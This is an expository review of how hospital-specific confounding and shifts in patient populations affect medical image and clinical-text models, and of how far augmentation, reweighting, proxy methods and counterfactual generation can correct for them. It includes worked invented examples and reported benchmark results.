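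Across the 58 outcomes, AUROC fell by an average of 0.069 when the sites were separate. Of the 56 outcomes that models could predict with mixed sites, 51 had lower scores, and 20 were no longer predictable. The table gives examples without colour treatment.

| Outcome to predict | AUROC, sites mixed | AUROC, sites separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
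| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three-year progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing tumour, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

In breast cancer, models entirely lost their apparent ability to predict a patient's ancestry from the tissue. Performance fell much less for outcomes with a clear basis in how the tissue looks. Models could still grade kidney tumours and distinguish the two main types of breast cancer almost as well as before. This contrast is good evidence that many of the lost predictions had relied on the site.

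The drop can also reflect factors other than shortcuts. A model does worse at a new site when the images look different from those it was trained on. Howard and colleagues add that separating the sites can hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one of them. Some of the mutations were also rare, which makes their scores noisy.

A more direct test used breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on other Chicago slides mistook Chicago patients of European ancestry for patients of African ancestry more often than models trained without Chicago slides. This would be expected if the models had learned to associate the appearance of the site's slides with ancestry, but the test included only three patients of European ancestry.

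Colour normalisation and augmentation helped only partly. With either, 17.5% to 26.8% of predictable outcomes became unpredictable when models were tested on separate sites, compared with 35.7% without. Accuracy still fell for most outcomes, from 85% of them with greyscale to 89% with strong colour augmentation. Howard and colleagues recommend continuing to use these techniques, but also testing on separate sites whenever the outcome varies between sites.

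### Linking the hospital to the diagnosis on purpose

Kömen and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test by directly controlling the link between hospital and diagnosis. They trained tumour classifiers on the features of CAMELYON16 patches. Every training set had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour. In the first version, each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. In the most extreme version, one hospital supplied all the tumour patches and the other all the normal ones. The test set stayed the same throughout, with the hospitals' roles reversed from that extreme version.

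With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%, even though the features revealed the hospital almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped clearly when five-sixths of the tumour patches came from one hospital, and fell below 50% in the extreme version. Stain normalisation helped with unbalanced data, but accuracy in the extreme version was still worse than guessing.

That version is harsher than most real situations, so the intermediate result is more relevant to practice. In its training data, "tumour" always coincides with "first hospital", so a classifier can fit the data equally well by learning either one. The test set reverses the pairing, so a classifier that learned to recognise the hospital gets every image wrong.

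In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues used a milder test, with whole slides instead of patches. They strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, but tested on slides with no such link. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy consistently fell as the link in training grew stronger, though the size of the loss varied greatly. The models CONCH and KEEP still distinguished two types of breast cancer accurately when the link was strong, but accuracy fell substantially for most other combinations of model and dataset.

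They also tried ComBat, which removes each hospital's characteristic shift and scale from the features. It lowered the average accuracy across the range of links in 34 of 48 comparisons and raised it in 14. This may be because, when most tumours come from one hospital, removing what is typical of that hospital also removes some of what is typical of tumours. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even combining stain normalisation with feature correction did not eliminate the losses in the PathoROB study.

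How easily a classifier could detect the hospital did not reliably predict these losses. Kömen and colleagues found that newer models, such as UNI and Virchow, generally contained stronger signatures by the linear test, yet their tumour classifiers were slightly more robust. The margin used by Grisi and colleagues was a better predictor. On Camelyon, models with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the link grew (a rank correlation of 0.88), though the correlation was weaker at hospitals absent from training (0.64). A linear classifier can detect even a faint trace of the hospital, while the margin reflects whether that trace is stronger than the signal from the tissue.

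### Where the best models stand

By late 2026, further training had brought several foundation models above 0.9 on the PathoROB index. Filiot and colleagues retrained ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains, and all ten improved. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar gains in seven models from a method called SPECTRA. The table gives the average index over PathoROB's three data sources.

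| Model | Original | Retrained by Filiot and colleagues | Retrained with SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | not tested |

Filiot and colleagues found the greatest improvement on Camelyon, where Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.019 to 0.702. None of the five Camelyon hospitals had contributed data to the retraining, so the improvement did not come from learning to ignore those particular hospitals.

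SPECTRA uses PLISM, a public dataset for which a laboratory cut neighbouring slices from the same tissue samples, stained them with 13 procedures and scanned each on seven scanners. SPECTRA trains a model to give matching spots similar features under any two of these conditions, and to give different spots dissimilar features. In the terms of Ilse and colleagues, the changes in stain and scanner are real interventions on style rather than simulated ones. They include differences between scanners that recolouring can't imitate.

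Training on artificially edited images can also help. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a foundation model with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in its features (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*).

After Filiot and colleagues retrained ten models to make their features more robust, all ten had a higher average score on 63 slide-level tasks, and nine predicted gene activity better. This suggests that most of what the retraining removed was irrelevant to the biology.

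The index scores call for some caution. SPECTRA's developers used PathoROB to decide which version of each retrained model to keep, which probably inflates SPECTRA's results on it. Filiot and colleagues had not published their training method as of September 2026, so others could not reproduce it. They also acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well a model copes with a shift in a specific task. Neither team repeated the tests in which hospital and diagnosis are deliberately linked, so it remains unclear how much less such a link would harm the retrained models. Because every PLISM image shows the same few tissue samples, training on PLISM can't prepare a model for hospitals whose patients differ.

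## Why can editing images not reproduce a change in patient population?

A model trained with perfect augmentation would ignore the stain, the scanner and every other trace of how a hospital produced its images. It could still give wrong answers at a new hospital, because the same tissue can mean different things in different groups of patients. Carvalho and colleagues call such differences between patients unfeasible to simulate, and better editing tools would not solve the problem.

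### What a confounder shift changes

In a confounder shift, hospitals differ in how common each value of a hidden confounder U is, but patients with the same value of U are alike everywhere. Writing P for the training hospital and Q for the new one,

$$P(U) \neq Q(U), \qquad P(X,Y \mid U) = Q(X,Y \mid U)$$

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) calls this a latent subgroup shift, because U divides the patients into unrecorded subgroups. The second condition is demanding. It requires, for example, that 80-year-olds at one hospital look and fare just like 80-year-olds at the other, which may not be true if the hospitals treat them differently.

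Patient populations differ between hospitals. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) selected several hospitals from eICU, a collection of intensive-care records. One had younger patients and more African American patients than average, and another had older patients. These records include demographics, which a model can use as inputs, whereas in a confounder shift the variable that matters is missing.

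### Why perfect style augmentation leaves the error in place

Divide an image into its content C and its style. A perfect style augmentation replaces the style with a random one that has nothing to do with the patient. Its effect on what the model learns follows in four steps:

1. Each altered copy shows the same patient's tissue and keeps the same label. If the developer makes equally many copies of every image, the joint distribution P(C, Y, U) stays exactly as it was.
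2. The random style contains no information about the label, so the best the model can do is learn P(Y | C), the probability of the label given the content.
3. This probability is an average over the hidden subgroups:

$$P(Y \mid C) = \sum_u P(Y \mid C,u)\,P(u \mid C)$$

4. At the new hospital, P(Y | C, u) is the same, but P(u | C) is not. If a subgroup is more common there, a patient with content C is more likely to belong to it.

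The model's probability is therefore wrong at the new hospital by

$$Q(Y \mid C) - P(Y \mid C) = \sum_u P(Y \mid C,u)\,\big[Q(u \mid C) - P(u \mid C)\big]$$

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the same expression for a model trained on the whole input, and point out that no amount of training data removes the error. Augmentation adds more images, but they come from the same mix of patients.

### An invented example

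Suppose a model predicts from a slide whether a patient's cancer will relapse. The hidden variable is whether doctors referred the patient early or late. An ambiguous tissue pattern appears in 30% of early referrals and 60% of late ones. Among patients with the pattern, 20% of early referrals relapse, compared with 70% of late ones. Late referrals make up 20% of patients at the training hospital and 80% at the new one. The table covers 1,000 patients at each hospital.

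| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Early referrals | 800 | 200 |
| Early referrals with the pattern | 240 | 60 |
| Early referrals with the pattern who relapse | 48 | 12 |
| Late referrals | 200 | 800 |
| Late referrals with the pattern | 120 | 480 |
| Late referrals with the pattern who relapse | 84 | 336 |
| **All patients with the pattern** | **360** | **540** |
| **All patients with the pattern who relapse** | **132 (37%)** | **348 (64%)** |

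The model learns that patients with the pattern have a 37% chance of relapse. If it predicts relapse only when the chance exceeds 50%, it predicts no relapse for all of them. This is the best available prediction at the training hospital. At the new hospital, it is wrong for 348 patients, while predicting relapse for everyone with the pattern would be wrong for only 192.

Recolouring every slide 1,000 times would give 360,000 images with the pattern, of which 132,000 would have the label "relapse". That is still 37%.

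The developer could change this figure by copying some patients' slides more often than others. Making 16 copies of each late referral's slide for every copy of each early referral's slide would produce the correct 64%. But the developer would need to know which patients were late referrals and how common late referrals are at the new hospital. Editing the copies would not help correct the figure, since exact duplicates would have the same effect.

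Editing how the tissue looks would not reproduce the change either. Even if a tool could make an early referral's tissue look exactly like a late referral's, the edited image would keep the original patient's label, although a late referral with such tissue would be more likely to relapse. To correct the labels, the developer would already have to know the relapse rates of both groups.

The prediction can go wrong even if the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose late referrals remain at 20%, but the new hospital takes tissue samples differently, so that the pattern appears in 10% of early referrals and 90% of late ones. If the relapse rates within each group stay the same, 142 of the 260 patients with the pattern relapse, or 55%, and the correct prediction flips again. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, that P(Y |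 X) can change when only the hidden variable's effect on the input changes.

The discussion above concerns predictions about patients as they arrive. When the task is instead to estimate what would happen if someone changed the input, some augmentations can reduce the bias from a hidden confounder. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) investigates this use.

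### When the mix of patients does not matter

The argument fails when P(Y | C, u) is the same for every subgroup. The subgroup probabilities then sum to 1 and drop out, so P(Y | C) is the same at both hospitals. The clearest case is when the content alone determines the label. If a patch contains unmistakable tumour cells, the correct label is "tumour" whether the patient is 40 or 80, and regardless of how many 80-year-olds the hospital treats.

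The patches in Camelyon17 come close to this, because a pathologist labelled them by looking at the same tissue. Any differences in cancer stage between the hospitals would mainly affect how often each kind of tissue appears. But the pathologist could also see the surrounding tissue, while the model's input is a square less than a tenth of a millimetre wide. Some patches are probably ambiguous at that size, and the best guess for them could depend on which tumours are common among the hospital's patients.

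Prognosis is different because whether a cancer relapses depends on treatment, general health and other things that a slide shows only faintly or not at all. Two patients with identical-looking tissue can have different chances of relapse, so the correct prediction for that tissue depends on the mix of patients.

Sepsis prediction has the same weakness. A fast heartbeat and a fever have many possible causes, and the likelihood of sepsis depends on what else is wrong with the patient. The meaning of the label can also change. Butler and colleagues note that the move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction, which changed who counted as having sepsis.

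Referral and admission policies can give two hospitals different patient populations even when they serve similar communities. Butler and colleagues point out that patients in hospital are typically sicker than those who visit a general practitioner, so a model developed on hospital admissions may give the wrong probabilities in primary care.

They also give an example in which heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the general population, but either can lead to admission. A specialised hospital admits only serious cases, so its patients without asthma tend to have worse heart failure than those with it. A model trained there would learn to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission for heart failure. The association would be weaker at a community hospital that admits patients more freely.

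Butler and colleagues suggest giving each training patient a weight of

$$W = \frac{1}{P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{asthma, heart failure})}$$

so that patients who were unlikely to be admitted count for more. Calculating the weights requires data on people whom the hospital did not admit, and no alteration of the admitted patients' records could supply it.

### Tissue that is rare in the training data

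A change in patients can harm a model's performance even when an image's content determines its correct label, because the model may have seen too few examples of some kinds of tissue. In another invented example, a rare type makes up 1% of tumours at the training hospital and 30% at the new one. Because the model has seen few rare tumours, it misses 40% of them but only 5% of common ones. It therefore misses about 5% of all tumours at the training hospital and 16% at the new one.

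More training patients with the rare tumour would help here. But in the relapse example, the learned figure would stay at 37% even with unlimited data from the training hospital.

Augmentation may help a little with rare tissue. If only three training patients have the rare tumour, recolouring their slides could stop the model from associating the tumour with the stain on those slides. But thousands of recoloured copies still show only three patients' tumours. Having too few such patients in the training data may partly explain the failure that Skrede and colleagues reported on early-stage bladder tumours.

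Any correction based on the training data is unreliable if a patient group is entirely missing from that data. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues therefore assume in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) that every value of the hidden variable found at the new hospital also occurs in the training data.

### Estimating the new mix of patients

If the training data record U, a developer can correct the model for a new hospital without retraining it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that

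$$Q(Y \mid X) \;\propto\; \sum_u P(Y \mid X,u)\,P(u \mid X)\,\frac{Q(u)}{P(u)}$$

In words, the model keeps its prediction for each subgroup but gives more weight to subgroups that are more common at the new hospital.

The ratio Q(u)/P(u) seems to require knowing who belongs to which subgroup at the new hospital, but unlabelled inputs can be enough to estimate it. In the relapse example, the pattern appears in 54% of the new hospital's patients. If q is the share of late referrals there, then

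$$0.3\,(1-q) + 0.6\,q = 0.54$$

so q = 0.8. Late referrals are four times as common as in training, and early referrals a quarter as common. At the training hospital, one third of the patients with the pattern were late referrals. Multiplying that third by 4 and the other two thirds by 1/4 gives 1.33 and 0.17, so 89% of the new hospital's patients with the pattern are late referrals. The corrected chance of relapse is 0.11 × 0.2 + 0.89 × 0.7 = 0.64, the right answer.

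This calculation assumes that the model detects the pattern equally well at both hospitals. If a darker stain caused the model to flag the pattern in 60% of the new patients, the equation would give q = 1, meaning every patient was a late referral. Style augmentation could help here, because a model unaffected by the stain gives a more reliable count of patients with the pattern.

### Using a recorded proxy

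The data often lack U itself but include a proxy, a variable that gives indirect information about it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of the region where a patient lives, which is a clue to income.

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, developed a method that needs a proxy in the training data but not at the new site:

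1. Train a network to predict the proxy from the input, but force it to do so by first assigning the input to a small number of groups. These groups stand in for the values of the hidden confounder.
2. Train a separate predictor of the label, called an expert, for each group. The experts share most of their layers, and the model averages their predictions according to how likely the input is to belong to each group.
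3. At the new site, use the unlabelled inputs to estimate how common each group is, and adjust the weights of the experts to match.

If there is no proxy, the method can use data from several sources with different mixes of patients, and only one source needs labels. The first step then predicts which source an input came from.

They first tested it on artificial data with three hidden groups, where the relationship between input and label differed greatly between groups. The groups made up 15%, 35% and 50% of the training data but 70%, 20% and 10% of the test data. Plain training reached 48.4% accuracy and the new method 89.6%. Three methods that look for a single predictor suited to all groups scored between 46.5% and 52.3%, even though they had access to the true groups during training. This is strong evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the researchers designed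 the data to satisfy them.

The results on US census data were more modest. For the first three tasks in the table, the hidden group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. The last two tasks used several sources instead of a proxy.

| Task | Hidden confounder | Extra information | Plain training | Best other method | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance, living independently | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
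| Public health coverage | Age | Artificial proxy | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | Artificial proxy | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | Several sources | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Moved home in the past year | State | Several sources | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The gain was large on the commuting task, where the best other method reached 56.2%, but the proxy there was artificial. Only the employment task had a real proxy, and an existing method, VREx, did almost as well on that task. None of the data came from hospitals or consisted of images.

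The method must also be able to tell the groups apart. Prashant and colleagues assume that each group has some inputs that belong to it with a probability above one half. The relapse example violates this assumption if the pattern is the model's only input, since only a third of the training patients with the pattern were late referrals. A whole slide contains much more information, and Prashant and colleagues argue that the assumption becomes more plausible as inputs get richer. They also assume that the confounder has a limited number of distinct values, which suits early and late referral better than age.

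A related method by Tsai and colleagues combines a proxy for the hidden variable with labelled data from several hospitals, and also needs the proxy at the new hospital. If the hidden variable has k categories, their result requires at least k training hospitals and a proxy with at least k categories. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so it could cover at most three categories, and it has no obvious proxy for its patients' age or other illnesses. For a continuous variable, no finite number of hospitals is enough in general, although the error may shrink as developers add more.

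### Summaries of each hospital and additional variables

Reddy and colleagues studied two other sources of information: summaries of each environment's data, and extra variables related to the confounder. In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicted that it fell as the input rose, a reversal called Simpson's paradox.

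Equations from a related simulation in the same paper show how this can happen. Leaving out random noise,

$$X = 0.3\,U, \qquad Y = X - 2U$$

In an invented medical example, U is how ill a patient is, X is the dose of a drug and Y is the recovery, all measured relative to an overall average, so they can be negative. Sicker patients get higher doses. A higher dose improves recovery, but being sicker worsens it more. In one training environment, U averages −2, so the average dose is −0.6 and the average recovery is 3.4. In the other, U averages 2, so the average dose is 0.6 and the average recovery is −3.4. A line fitted to recovery against dose across both environments slopes downwards, as if the drug did harm.

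In the simulation with the reversed trend, Reddy and colleagues compared four linear models:

- **The input alone** gave the wrong direction. Methods designed for distribution shift, including IRM and Group DRO, behaved similarly.
- **The input and summaries of its environment**, such as the mean and spread of X, gave the right direction, but the predictions were still limited.
- **The input and another variable affected by U** predicted better in new environments.
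- **The input and U itself** predicted best, as expected.

The summaries help because an environment's average dose indicates roughly how ill its patients are. Computing them requires a batch of inputs from the new hospital, but no labels.

This approach uses information about the hospital, which augmentation tries to remove. A site signature can help a model infer the patient population at hospitals included in training, but it is less useful at a new hospital, whose signature was not in the training data. A summary of the tissue itself, such as how often a pattern appears, is more likely to remain useful there.

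Forcing a model to use only relationships that are stable across hospitals can also make its predictions worse. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, argue that a purely causal predictor is robust to large changes in the observed inputs but leaves out the confounder's effect on the outcome. When the confounder shifts, plain training may adjust better because it uses any correlation that gives information about the confounder.

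Reddy and colleagues used real tabular data to test whether additional variables help predict outcomes such as hospital readmission and diabetes. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on increasingly large sets of variables. Its average accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with only the variables known to cause the outcome, 76.7% after adding those that plausibly cause it, and 77.0% with every available variable.

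Almost all of the gain came from variables that may cause the outcome directly, so the gain is weak evidence that proxies for a hidden confounder help. The last step added only 0.3 points for XGBoost and reduced a neural network's accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%.

The paper's evidence that confounder shifts are common in these datasets is also weak. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounding when covariate, label and concept shift occur together, but other causes could produce the same combination. They measure concept shift as the information the environment gives about the label once the inputs are known. They report values of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, although a yes-or-no label can't contain more than 1 bit of information.

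## When can augmentation reduce the bias from a hidden confounder?

Augmentation can reduce the bias when a hidden confounder has created a misleading link in the training data, such as one between stain colour and disease. Randomising the stain colour can break that link, even if no one has measured the confounder. However, augmentation can't correct a model for the confounder becoming more or less common at a new hospital.

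Let C be the content of an image, S its style and U the confounder. If the style reveals nothing more about the label once C and U are known, a model trained on the original images learns

$$P(Y \mid C,S) = \sum_u P(Y \mid C,u)\,P(u \mid C,S)$$

Style S matters here only because it is evidence of the patient's hidden subgroup u. Randomising style replaces P(u | C, S) with P(u | C), so the model can no longer use the stain to infer the subgroup.

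### Painting out pen marks

Butler and colleagues work through the earlier example of dermatologists' pen marks, which can mislead a model that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Their causal graph includes these paths:

- disease → skin appearance → image
- disease → biopsy result (the label)
- skin appearance → pen marks → image
- institution → pen marks

Institutions may also differ in which patients they refer for a biopsy, so an institution's marking habits can become another predictor of the biopsy result.

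In an invented example, a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, of which 200 are malignant. Its doctors mark 90% of the malignant lesions and 20% of the benign ones in ink. A model that relied only on the ink would be right 82% of the time. At a clinic where nurses circle every lesion in ink before photographing it, the same model would classify every lesion as malignant. If the share of malignant lesions were the same, it would be right 20% of the time.

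Butler and colleagues suggest painting out the marks with an image generator and training only on the cleaned images. Comparing a model's predictions before and after the edit also shows whether the model relied on the marks. The developer doesn't need to know why institutions mark differently.

A model trained only on clean skin might still react unpredictably to ink. The developer could remove ink from new images too, or add marks at random to benign and malignant lesions alike. Either way, the model can no longer use the dermatologist's judgement, which was real evidence at the original clinic. Butler and colleagues ask whether enough signal remains without such cues, but they offer the case as an illustration and report no experiment.

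Painting out marks would not help with a change in the patients themselves, such as more people with a family history of melanoma.

### Augmentation as an instrument

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues give a more general theory in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They start from instrumental variables, a tool that economists use to estimate causes and effects when they can't observe a confounder. An instrumental variable Z meets three main conditions:

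- It changes the input X.
- It affects the outcome Y only through X.
- It is independent of the confounder.

The earlier invented drug example shows how this works. Sicker patients get higher doses and recover less well, so the dose looks less useful than it is. Now suppose a rota assigns each patient at random to a doctor who prescribes one unit more than usual or one unit less (Z = 1 or −1):

$$X = 0.3\,U + Z, \qquad Y = X - 2U$$

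If U has a variance of 1, a line fitted to recovery against dose has a slope of 0.45, although the true effect is 1. The two doctors' patients are equally ill on average, so comparing the two groups gives the correct effect. Their average doses and average recoveries both differ by 2, and 2/2 = 1.

Good instruments are hard to find for images, so Akbar and colleagues use augmentation instead. They assume that the outcome follows

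$$Y = f(X) + \varepsilon(U) + \text{noise}$$

and that an augmentation g leaves the true function unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). Augmentation is then a simulated intervention on X. The random setting G, such as an angle of rotation, changes the input and is independent of the confounder because a computer drew it at random.

G falls short of a full instrument in one respect. Since the augmentation never changes the outcome, G carries no information about Y, and the usual method can't single out one answer. Akbar and colleagues therefore call G "IV-like" and add the ordinary training error to the instrumental-variable error:

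$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(Y,\ \mathbb{E}[h(GX)\mid G]\big)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(Y,\ h(GX)\big)\big]$$

Here h is the model, ℓ is the loss and α is the weight on the ordinary error. Because the average outcome is the same for every setting of the augmentation, the first term, with squared error, penalises a model whose average prediction changes with the setting. In the linear case, Akbar and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training against the worst augmentation within a certain size. This partly addresses the objection of Carvalho and colleagues that altered copies alone do not impose invariance.

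### How much bias remains?

Akbar and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with unlimited data, ordinary training on augmented data never gives a more biased estimate of f than training on the original data. The estimate is less biased only if the augmentation alters features that carry some of the confounding. They advise developers to use outcome-preserving augmentations generously, since in theory these can only help.

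This advice is too optimistic in practice. The theorem requires augmentations that preserve the outcome exactly, and Ilse and colleagues found that using every available augmentation did much worse than using a few.

Augmentation also leaves the bias in features it can't alter. Suppose a tissue score a and a stain score s both rise with a hidden severity U:

$$a = U + e_1, \qquad s = U + e_2, \qquad Y = a + U$$

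Suppose also that U, e₁ and e₂ are independent, each with variance 1. The correct weights are 1 for tissue and 0 for stain, but plain training gives 1.33 and 0.33. Fully randomising the stain gives 1.5 and 0. The paper's measure of total bias falls from 0.67 to 0.5, but the weight on tissue moves further from its correct value, because tissue is now the only input that carries information about severity.

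Akbar and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, coloured digits and a small optical device. They kept the augmented datasets the same size as the originals, so the gains did not come from more examples. In the simulation, augmentation reduced the bias and the combined method reduced it further. However, they had built the augmentation from the true function, which nobody would know in practice.

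The optical device is a more realistic test. A laptop screen showed 3-by-3-pixel images, a webcam recorded them, and a sensor measured the light from the screen. A hidden variable controlled two lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the sensor. The task was to estimate the effect of the image on the sensor. The table gives the average error over 12 datasets on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect estimate. Plain training had an error of about 0.83.

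| Augmentation | Ordinary training on augmented data | Combined method, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.617 | 0.619 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| All of these | 0.513 | 0.509 |

Augmentation clearly helped, but the extra instrumental-variable term made little difference except with random noise, where the gain was still smaller than the standard error of either score.

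Much of the bias also remained. A score of 0.5 on this scale means the estimate is as far from the truth as assuming the image has no effect. The best results were only about as good as that assumption, though plain training was far worse.

None of the experiments used hospital data, and the theory fits some hospital tasks better than others because it assumes that the input is a cause of the outcome. That assumption is reasonable when the outcome is a label that a pathologist assigns after looking at a slide, but not when a model predicts relapse from an image of a tumour, since the image does not cause the relapse.

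### Rewriting clinical notes

No simple formula can change a doctor's writing style the way stain jitter changes a slide's colours. Feder, Wald and colleagues faced this problem in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) when predicting patients' conditions from clinical notes. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a model can learn to recognise a caregiver's style instead of the condition, a shortcut that may fail at another hospital.

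Ideally, every caregiver would write a note about every patient. With N patients and K caregivers, training would then minimise

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\,y_i\big)$$

where x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of the note that caregiver c would have written about patient i. The label stays the same, while the style no longer predicts it.

If one caregiver mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it, simply imitating that caregiver's notes may invent blood pressure readings for other patients. Feder and colleagues avoid this by using auxiliary data, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that these data capture everything that affects both which caregiver writes a note and what the note contains. The confounding between caregiver and text therefore can't be entirely hidden, which is a stronger requirement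 than random recolouring has.

Their main method is called difference-in-differences because it compares changes instead of levels. A language model first turns each note into a list of numbers. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a patient i who has an earlier progress note and a later discharge summary.
2. Find a similar patient j who had the same caregiver at first, but whose discharge summary came from caregiver c.
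3. Calculate how patient j's notes changed between the two dates.
4. Add that change to patient i's earlier note:

$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + \big(x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}}\big)$$

For example, if patient j's notes moved from (3, 4) to (6, 4) and patient i's earlier note was (2, 5), the estimated summary is (5, 5). The change in patient j's notes reflects both the new caregiver's style and whatever happened to patient j in hospital. The estimate is accurate only if patient i's notes would have changed in the same way under caregiver c.

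### Why not just reweight the notes?

Giving more weight to rare combinations of caregiver and condition can also break the link. Each note gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

Suppose two caregivers write 500 notes each, and half of all the notes concern patients with the condition. If one caregiver writes 95% of the notes about the condition and the other writes 95% of the rest, only 50 notes break the pattern. Each of these 50 gets a weight of 10, compared with 0.53 for the others, so together they make up half the total weight. The effective sample size of the 1,000 weighted notes is only about 190.

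Accurate rewriting avoids this loss because every patient's note appears in both styles. Feder and colleagues support this argument by proving an upper limit on the error. For reweighting, the limit rises as the link between caregiver and condition gets stronger. The limit for augmentation does not, but it includes a term for how much the generated notes differ from the ones caregivers would have written, and more training data doesn't reduce that term.

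Simulations by Feder and colleagues show the same trade-off. With 600 training examples and a strong misleading link, augmentation beat reweighting even when the edits made only about a fifth of the correct change. With a larger training set, reweighting did better than augmentation with edits this poor.

### Results on notes from other hospitals

Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, and tested them on separate collections that stood in for unseen hospitals. When the models predicted patients' conditions, augmentation raised precision (the share of the model's findings that are correct) by more than 7 percentage points over plain training, and recall (the share of true cases found) by more than 8. Reweighting, IRM and Group DRO gave smaller improvements.

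The table gives results for two other tasks. One was to find demographic details in notes from the unseen hospitals. The other was to predict restaurant ratings from reviews, after the researchers had created a misleading link between the rating and whether the review mentioned food.

| Training method | Demographic details (F1) | Restaurant ratings (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.9% | 64% |
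| Extra text from a language model, without causal guidance | 66.5% | 62% |
| Reweighting | 70.0% | 68% |
| Causally guided augmentation | 71.9% | 75% |

Unguided text made both results slightly worse, so the gains did not come merely from adding more text. On restaurant reviews without the artificial link, causally guided augmentation scored 84% and plain training scored 85%. This lack of improvement is expected from a method that works by breaking a misleading link.

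The tests on unseen hospitals are good evidence that augmentation can help with real clinical data. But they do not show how much of the improvement came from ignoring caregivers' styles, because the hospitals also differed in other ways.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) notes that training on edited text has often helped less than expected on new kinds of text. Earlier researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in the edits. The paper's method, which adds two constraints to training, improved performance by 1.0% to 5.9%.

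### Can an image generator copy the confounding?

Painting out pen marks requires a generator that can separate the marks from the lesion. If nearly all the unmarked lesions in its training data were benign, it might learn to make lesions look more benign when it removes the ink. An edited image of a malignant lesion would then keep its label but lose some of the evidence for it. Stain jitter avoids this problem because it uses a fixed formula and random numbers, so it can't learn which tissue usually goes with which colour.

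Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, studied this difficulty. They measured the confounding between the feature that determines the label, Z₀, and another feature, Zᵢ. In their causal graph, neither feature causes the other, and the measure equals twice their mutual information:

$$\mathrm{CNF}(Z_0;Z_i) = 2\,I(Z_0;Z_i)$$

It is zero only when the two features are independent. Many standard augmentations do not bring it to zero. For instance, if the digit 1 is nearly always white on green, the piece CutMix pastes into another image still shows part of a white 1 on green.

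To fix this, they generated images in which the label's own feature, such as the shape of a digit, varies independently of the colours. They trained the generator only on the part of the training data without the misleading link, so that it would not learn that link.

They tested this on digits whose shape, colour and background appeared in fixed combinations 95% of the time, on a similar set with textures instead of colours, and on celebrity photographs in which hair colour was linked to sex. The test images did not have these links. The table gives accuracy for a diffusion model, which forms an image by gradually removing noise, and for a GAN, an older type of generator.

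| Training method | Coloured digits | Textured digits | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Unconfounded images only | 48.9% | 44.0% | 83.0% |
| All images, with extra copies of the unconfounded ones | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| CutMix | 32.0% | 16.6% | 91.1% |
| Images from a GAN | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
| Images from a diffusion model | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

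The diffusion model greatly improved results on the digits, while the GAN made them worse than plain training, even though it followed the same causal method. A correct causal graph is therefore not enough if the generator produces poor images. Copying the unconfounded images worked better than every generator except the diffusion model.

In another test, the label was whether a person was smiling, which was again linked to sex. Training on the unconfounded images alone reached 88.5%, compared with 87.4% for the diffusion model and 80.9% for plain training. The unconfounded share was larger this time, with at least 3,000 images of each combination of sex and expression, and generating more images did not help.

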